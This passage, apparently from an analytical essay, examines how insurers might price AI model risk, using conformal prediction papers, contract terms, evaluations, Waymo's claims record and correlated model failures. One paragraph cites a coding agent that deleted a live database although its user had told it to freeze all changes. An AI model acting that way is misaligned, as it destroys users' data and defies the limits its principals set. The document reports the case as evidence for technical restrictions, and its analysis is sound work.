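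These rights can save an insurer a lot of money. If the screening model's error jumped to 36% at the start of the year, a guarantee of 20% would cost the insurer about €800,000 over the year. An insurer that noticed and paused after a month would pay about €67,000. The factory would bear the rest, so a guarantee with a right to pause protects it much less against a lasting fall in performance than it appears to.

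### Estimating the failure rate for a price

Munich Re also says it can price model performance automatically and in real time, and refers readers to two research papers that its staff co-wrote. Both use *conformal prediction*, a method that normally starts with a desired reliability, such as 95%, and calculates how wide a range around a prediction must be to achieve it. The papers instead start with the range that a guarantee allows and estimate how often the correct answer will fall outside it.

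Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, do this for models that predict a number. For a property valuation that must be within 10%, and with no shift, the simplest version works like this:

1. Take past sales that the developer kept out of training, and record how far each valuation was from the sale price.
2. Count the valuations that missed by more than 10%, and add one.
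3. Divide by the number of sales plus one.

The method adds a small cushion to the validation error. If 12 of 200 valuations missed, the estimate is 13/201, or 6.5%, compared with 6% from a simple count. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true failure rate, but an individual estimate can still be too low. Under covariate shift, the method weights each past case by how common such cases are in deployment, as in the reweighting methods described earlier.

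The researchers tested the method on simulated data, counting a prediction as a failure if it missed by more than 10 units. The quantity being predicted had a standard deviation of about 20. Without a shift, the average estimate was cautious for all four kinds of model and every size of data set, from 100 to 1,000 cases. The researchers then shifted the inputs by increasing amounts. Under mild shifts, all versions remained cautious. Under stronger shifts, the weighted versions remained cautious, but the unweighted ones underestimated the failure rate on average. The weighted estimates also became much more variable.

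The researchers constructed this shift to be a covariate shift and gave the method the exact weights. An insurer could not count on the shift being of this kind, or on knowing the weights exactly. Singh, Sarna and colleagues name arbitrary shifts as a problem for future work.

Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, extend the idea to models that choose between classes. They compared the conformal method with ordinary ways of calibrating a model's confidence on five image collections, with calibration and test images always drawn from the same population. The conformal method generally did best on the three collections with about 100 classes or fewer. Histogram binning, which corrects confidence separately within each band, did best on the two with more classes. They conclude that the conformal method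 was cautious throughout, although for one collection they report this only for most models. They have no theorem guaranteeing that the method is cautious for classifiers.

The published algorithm also seems unsuitable for a fairly accurate model like the screening model. It scores each calibration case by adding up the model's probabilities from the most probable class down to the correct one, so the score is never below the model's confidence in its answer. For a new case, the estimated chance of error is roughly the share of calibration scores at or above the model's confidence in that case. Without a shift, a random calibration score has at least an even chance of being that high, so the average estimate can't be much below 50%, even for a model that is always right. For the ten deployment cases in the earlier confidence example, the algorithm estimates an error of 70%, while other methods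 estimated 22.5% to 40%. The good results reported for some accurate networks are hard to reconcile with this, so the researchers' code may differ from the published algorithm.

Ghandwani and colleagues acknowledge that most practical problems involve data drift and that their method doesn't yet handle it.

### Contract terms and length

An insurer can also require the customer to run the model in a particular way. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose making the alert threshold a condition of cover, since the insurer can verify it from logs. In their screening example, 0.8% of the women have cancer, so the threshold with the highest accuracy flags almost nobody and catches about 1% of cancers. The threshold that minimises losses in the worst 5% of scenarios flags 15.9% of examinations and catches 67% of cancers. Using the accuracy-maximising threshold instead raises those losses by 77%.

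Such a condition doesn't benefit every customer. A screening provider that already minimised its average loss would be worse off with the insurance and the required threshold, because the extra false alarms would cost more than the reduced risk was worth. The case study takes the model's error rates at each threshold as known and varies only the costs of errors between scenarios. Its premiums are 20% to 24% above expected payments, but that margin includes no allowance for uncertainty about the error rates.

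The paper then considers how long a contract should last if the model gradually gets worse. Renewing means checking and retraining the model, which costs money. Waiting means carrying more risk than the insurer priced at the start. If the yearly cost of that extra risk grows steadily at a rate *s*, and each renewal costs *C*, then renewing every *T* years has an average yearly cost of

$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{sT}{2}$$

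which is lowest at $T=\sqrt{2C/s}$. Suppose a renewal costs €20,000 and the cost of the extra risk rises by €10,000 a year. Renewing every two years costs an average of €20,000 a year, while renewing every year or every four years costs €25,000. If the model deteriorated four times as fast, the best interval would be one year.

In the mammography example, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that a measure of how well the model separates cancers from healthy cases declines by about 10% in the first year under slow drift and 45% under fast drift. They set the cost of renewal at 5% of the initial worst-case loss. The best renewal times, in months, were:

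| Use | Drift | Threshold unchanged | Threshold readjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Slow | 25.4 | Almost the same |
| Screening | Fast | 11.5 | Almost the same |
| Diagnosis | Slow | 32.0 | 46.5 |
| Diagnosis | Fast | 25.4 | Never |

"Never" means that the extra risk levels off before it is large enough to justify the cost of renewal. Readjusting the threshold doesn't repair the model, so the extra risk stays above its initial level until the model is retrained.

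These times depend on assumed rates of steady decline, and the paper assumes no sudden changes during a contract. But the new supplier's parts could arrive a week after the policy begins and immediately raise the error from 18% to 44.1%. At 100,000 parts a year and €50 per mistake, an insurer covering every mistake would then expect to pay about €109,000 more each month than it had priced for, until it could end or reprice the cover.

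## Whether a model can be priced before it has an operating record

The screening model's validation results and its 55% flag rate left its insurer with four explanations, which implied expected claims of anything from €750,000 to €2.2 million a year. The argument that the insurer needs an operating record to do better has five premises:

1. A premium needs an estimate of expected losses under the conditions of the policy period.
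2. Those conditions differ from the conditions of the tests.
3. A label-free estimate of the error holds only under an assumed kind of shift.
4. Unlabelled data can't confirm that assumption.
5. Observed outcomes from operation can.

The conclusion is that a reliable price, meaning one whose estimate of expected losses rests on evidence and not just on the insurer's judgment, requires operational observations. This doesn't follow from the premises, because although observed outcomes from operation may settle the question, the premises don't rule out other ways of settling it.

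### Selling cover without a claims history

Insurers often cover risks that have no claims history, which seems to contradict the first premise. They cap their payments, exclude causes they can't assess and charge extra for uncertainty. For example, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurance pricing for commercial nuclear power was remarkably accurate by the 1970s despite very little data.

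Suppose the screening model's insurer pays €50 for each mistake beyond a 20% error rate, up to €200,000 a year:

| Explanation for the flag rate | Error | Payment without a cap | Payment with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 15% | €0 | €0 |
| Covariate shift | 27.2% | €360,000 | €200,000 |
| A smeared lens | 39% | €950,000 | €200,000 |
| A new supplier's marked parts | 44.1% | €1,205,000 | €200,000 |

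The insurer now knows the most it can lose, but the right price still depends on how likely label shift is. If the insurer thinks the chance is 75%, the pure premium is €50,000, but if the chance is really 25%, its expected payout is €150,000. The cap limits the loss from that mistake but doesn't make the estimate more accurate. A premium of €200,000 would always be enough, but no factory would pay that much for cover that pays out at most the same amount.

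Exclusions help more, because they narrow the risks the insurer has to price. Excluding parts from new suppliers, for example, shifts the risk in the last row of the table to the factory.

The nuclear example is harder to answer because it suggests that engineering knowledge can make up for a short operating record. But reactors change slowly, so even a little experience with them stays relevant for a long time. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of development, deployment and learning at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents.

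Selling a policy doesn't show that the insurer has priced it well, either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts that critics of relying on insurers to regulate industries point to cases where insurers underpriced risks to win market share. Technology companies can already buy ordinary liability cover with an AI clause added. The insurance consultant Joerg Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that insurers base the premium on revenue, headcount, line of business and past claims, without assessing the model.

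### Whether the tests resemble the job

Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges cover for insurers, supported the second premise in a June 2026 report, arguing that current methods of evaluating AI models are unfit for underwriting (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Most evaluations use benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed tasks. Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, said that benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers want to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers' models could fail together.

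Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) gives the report's reasons in more detail. A model with a high benchmark score can still invent facts or misread instructions in ways that create legal liability. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Many scores, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 98% on a programming test, are also so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish one customer's risk from another's.

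Gallagher Re wants independent evaluators to test models with realistic inputs, under attack and again after each update, according to Global Reinsurance. The evaluators would also measure how often models state falsehoods and how consistent their decisions are. Gallagher Re doesn't conclude that insurers must also wait for an operating record. In Pocock's words, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." His example was Anthropic's Mythos, which only a vetted group of partners could use at the time. Gallagher Re has a commercial interest in this market, and in its own research it identifies AI liability insurance as the next major area of growth.

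The opposite objection is that the tests may resemble the job closely enough for the validation error to be the right basis for the price. In a factory with one supplier, a fixed camera and constant lighting, the error might stay at 18% for years, and nobody would need deployment labels. The second premise is therefore true of only some deployments.

But validation data can't show that conditions will stay the same for the next year. A contract can help by covering only named suppliers and approved lighting, much as Munich Re insures a single specified task. The price is then reliable if those terms cover everything that affects the error, but a smear on the lens could still raise the error to 39% without breaching them.

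### Testing instead of waiting

The third and fourth premises follow from the impossibility result. An insurer that accepts both might still trust a label-free estimator, with a margin based on the estimator's past errors, but it can know those errors only from labelled deployments. It would therefore be using other customers' operating records in place of this customer's.

Trout and colleagues propose using tests of the particular system as "quasi-actuarial" data. Their premium formula is

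$$\text{premium}=\frac{\text{severity}\times\text{probability}\times\text{exposure}\times a_1\times a_2\times a_3}{1-\text{profit margin}}$$

where $a_1$ adjusts for the system's design and safeguards, $a_2$ for the industry and $a_3$ for losses that could hit many customers at once. Severity is the cost of a failure. The probability comes from performance evaluations, which run the system on simulated versions of its real work and count how often it fails.

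Suppose the factory's agent returns 10,000 parts a year, fails on 1% of simulated returns and costs €300 per failure. Expected losses are €30,000 a year. With adjustments of 0.8 for safeguards, 1 for the industry and 1.2 for shared losses, and a 10% profit margin, the premium is €32,000. If the agent fails on 3% of real returns, claims will average €90,000 a year. The 0.8 may also count the safeguards twice, because the 1% already includes their effect if the evaluators tested the agent with them switched on.

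Simulated cases come with labels, so this estimate isn't label-free. It assumes that the simulation resembles real use, rather than assuming a particular kind of shift. OpenAI's forecasts from simulated ChatGPT conversations were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but one was off by a factor of about 21.

Trout and colleagues estimate severity from the cost of similar incidents and from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail. They describe red-teaming as a way to find the upper limit of the harm, but the worst failure that testers find is a lower limit on the worst possible one, since a more skilful attacker might find something worse.

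A technical restriction gives a firmer upper limit. If the payment system rejects any transfer above €500 and allows 20 a day, the agent can't transfer more than €10,000 a day. An instruction is much weaker because the agent may not follow it. In one of the paper's examples, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had told it to freeze all changes.

The third part of their proposal is *usage telemetry*, automatic records of how much a customer uses the system and what it does. A company that occasionally summarises documents and one that runs many customer-service agents might have the same revenue but very different exposure. With telemetry, an insurer would know the number of uses, and might see that a customer-support agent had started giving financial advice. But the records don't usually show whether the advice was right, so without outcomes, even a million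 of them are only unlabelled deployment data.

The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI systems and arranges insurance for them. Other authors work for insurers, the broker Aon, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, though the paper says that the listed authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Proeve objects that when the evaluator is also the insurer, the evidence isn't independent. He also says he has seen no public demonstration that a test score predicts how often losses occur and what they cost.

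### Prices from an agent's logs

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, set prices from *traces*, the logs of an agent's actions and messages. Their method has three steps:

1. Sort each action into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money.
2. Score its risk, mainly by how hard it is to reverse and how much it could affect. An action that only reads data scores zero.
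3. Combine the scores with the customer's assets and the contract terms to estimate the expected claim.

The expected claim is

$$L=p\,v\,(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\max(S-D,0),C)\big]$$

where *p* is the probability of a claim, *v* a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, ρ the share the customer keeps, *S* the loss, *D* the deductible and *C* the limit. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of causing a €50,000 loss, with *v* at 0.9, ρ at 10%, a €5,000 deductible and a €30,000 limit. The limit applies, so *L* is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × €30,000, or €243.

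On 25,000 simulated runs, charging every customer of the same product the same price differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per run. Prices based on traces differed by $569. But the researchers calculated the expected losses with their own rules, using the traces and customer details rather than real claims, so the $569 figure mostly shows that a price using the same information can reproduce those rules.

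Another test used 1,000 real runs of coding agents. Calling in a human reviewer when the trace suggested it was worth the cost reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The agents' actions were real, but rules again determined the losses, with dollar amounts based on 31 public incidents rather than settled insurance claims. In an audit, experts accepted 295 of 300 labels, which supports the rules but not the dollar amounts. In a separate check on real coding runs, the risk score had an AUC of only 0.637 for identifying the dangerous ones.

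Xu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They present their results as evidence about which pricing policies work better, not as final insurance rates, and expect real claims to replace their assumed severities. They also restrict the method to agents with a fixed kind of task and limited permissions, because runs of an unrestricted agent aren't comparable enough. Their method therefore needs an operating record, first for the traces and later for the claims.

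### What driverless cars' mileage showed

A short record can be enough to price frequent mistakes. Before the policy starts, the factory could run the screening model alongside its inspectors without acting on the model's answers. This trial would provide the same kind of evidence as an operating record. A result like that of the earlier 200-part audit would put the pure premium between €1.05 million and €1.7 million. Rare and expensive mistakes take much longer to measure, as the record of the robotaxi company Waymo shows.

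Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared the cars' liability claims with those of human drivers. The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix and found no claims for injuries, according to Waymo (2023). The second covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo (2024) says that the human baseline came from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Human Progress quotes the company's counts, from which the intervals below follow if the expected numbers are exact:

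| Claims | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

Both injury claims were still open. Compared with only newer human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

The first study alone could not have supported a large discount for injuries. At the human rate in the second study, 3.8 million miles would produce about four injury claims. The cars had none, which was good evidence that they were safer, but was also compatible with a true rate only 23% lower than the human rate.

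The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, later examined about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

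For every 100 crashes by human drivers over the same distance, Waymo had 24 in Phoenix and 65 in San Francisco. An insurer that priced San Francisco coverage from the Phoenix ratio would have expected just over a third of the actual crashes.

The record has other limits. Swiss Re assessed Waymo in an unpaid partnership with the company, and the work covered only cities, according to Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream*. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles, still too few to analyse deaths separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death in RAND's calculation.

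NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, says insurers need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before they can rate automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses Waymo's mileage to demonstrate one way of pricing with credibility weighting when operating conditions change.

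### When the record goes out of date

Trout and colleagues object to relying on past losses mainly because AI changes too quickly. They say that the length of the tasks coding agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to affect prices. An insurer may therefore know little about a current agent even if it has excellent records of the previous year's.

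They estimate that from 2023 to 2025, recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the two years. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the largest losses are growing, from a refund policy invented by an airline's chatbot in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. If the average loss per incident grew fivefold while the incident rate fell by 80%, the expected loss per use wouldn't change, and an insurer that updated only the incident rate would charge a fifth of what it needed.

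This objection weakens the fifth premise, since past outcomes confirm an assumption only for the period they come from. But tests go out of date too, and Trout and colleagues recommend repeating them as often as every quarter. Which evidence is more useful depends on what has changed. A fresh test is probably more useful than last year's claims if the vendor has replaced the model but the factory's work is the same. If the factory has new suppliers but still uses the same model, a recent audit is more useful than repeating the old test.

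### One model behind many policies

An operating record is least informative about failures that many customers share. Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that this concentration is the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover, because one faulty model could cause losses for many policyholders at once. The paper uses public descriptions rather than signed contracts, so it shows what insurers say they cover but not what they would pay.

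One of their six conditions for insurability is that losses are independent. They cite Kevin Kalinich of Aon, also one of Trout's co-authors, who said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but couldn't readily price a model provider's mistake that caused "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

Xu and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose that in a normal year the average claim per customer is *A*, but with probability *q* the shared model fails and the average rises to *B*. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

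$$q(1-q)(B-A)^2$$

and not zero. If *A* is €100,000, *B* is €2 million and *q* is 2%, the expected claim per customer is €138,000 and the standard deviation is €266,000. Adding more customers with the same model won't reduce it further.

The 2% is also very hard to check. A thousand factories that operate for a year without a shared failure provide only one year of evidence about shared failures. Even after ten such years, the 95% upper limit on the yearly chance of a shared failure would be 26%, assuming that chance stayed constant.

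Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This exclusion makes the remaining risk easier to price, but it leaves customers without cover for failures they can't control. Applying it also requires logs good enough to establish whether the underlying model or the customer's own software caused the loss.

### A claims record for software agents

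A record like Waymo's for the factory's agent would have to contain:

| In the driverless-car record | For an agent that returns parts |
|---|---|
| Miles driven without a human | Returns completed without human review |
| Cities covered | Suppliers, software tools and spending permissions |
| Property and injury claims | Wrong refunds, lost goods and damaged records, with causes and amounts paid |
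| Human drivers' claims in the same areas | Claims when staff handled similar returns |

It would also need the model's version, instructions and safeguards for each return, and any claims still open. Some mistakes never lead to a complaint, so someone would have to check a random sample of returns that appeared to go well.

To estimate a failure rate, an insurer needs to know how many uses ended safely as well as how many failed. IIHS could calculate a meaningful crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteered its mileage. Public databases of AI incidents also don't record how much the systems were used, and Trout and colleagues say these databases rarely if ever include exact costs.

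An insurer comparing the agent with the staff also needs to define failure the same way for both. IIHS reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and judged that only 22% would probably have been reported to the police if a human had been driving. An agent's log may likewise record every small error, while staff correct their own without reporting them. Comparing paid claims would avoid some of this bias.

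If staff cause one paid claim per 2,000 returns, the agent would need about 6,000 returns without a claim to show, by the 3/*n* rule, that it does no worse. At 10,000 returns a year, this would take just over seven months. If the vendor replaced the model every four months, no version would run long enough for the factory to finish the record.

Ten similar factories could collect 6,000 returns in about three weeks, plus the time it takes for claims to appear. They would need to use the same version of the model for the same kind of task with similar permissions, which is why Xu and colleagues insist on defined roles. If the insurer also kept each factory's test results from before its cover began, it could compare them with the later claims to see whether the tests predict losses, which Proeve says he hasn't seen demonstrated.
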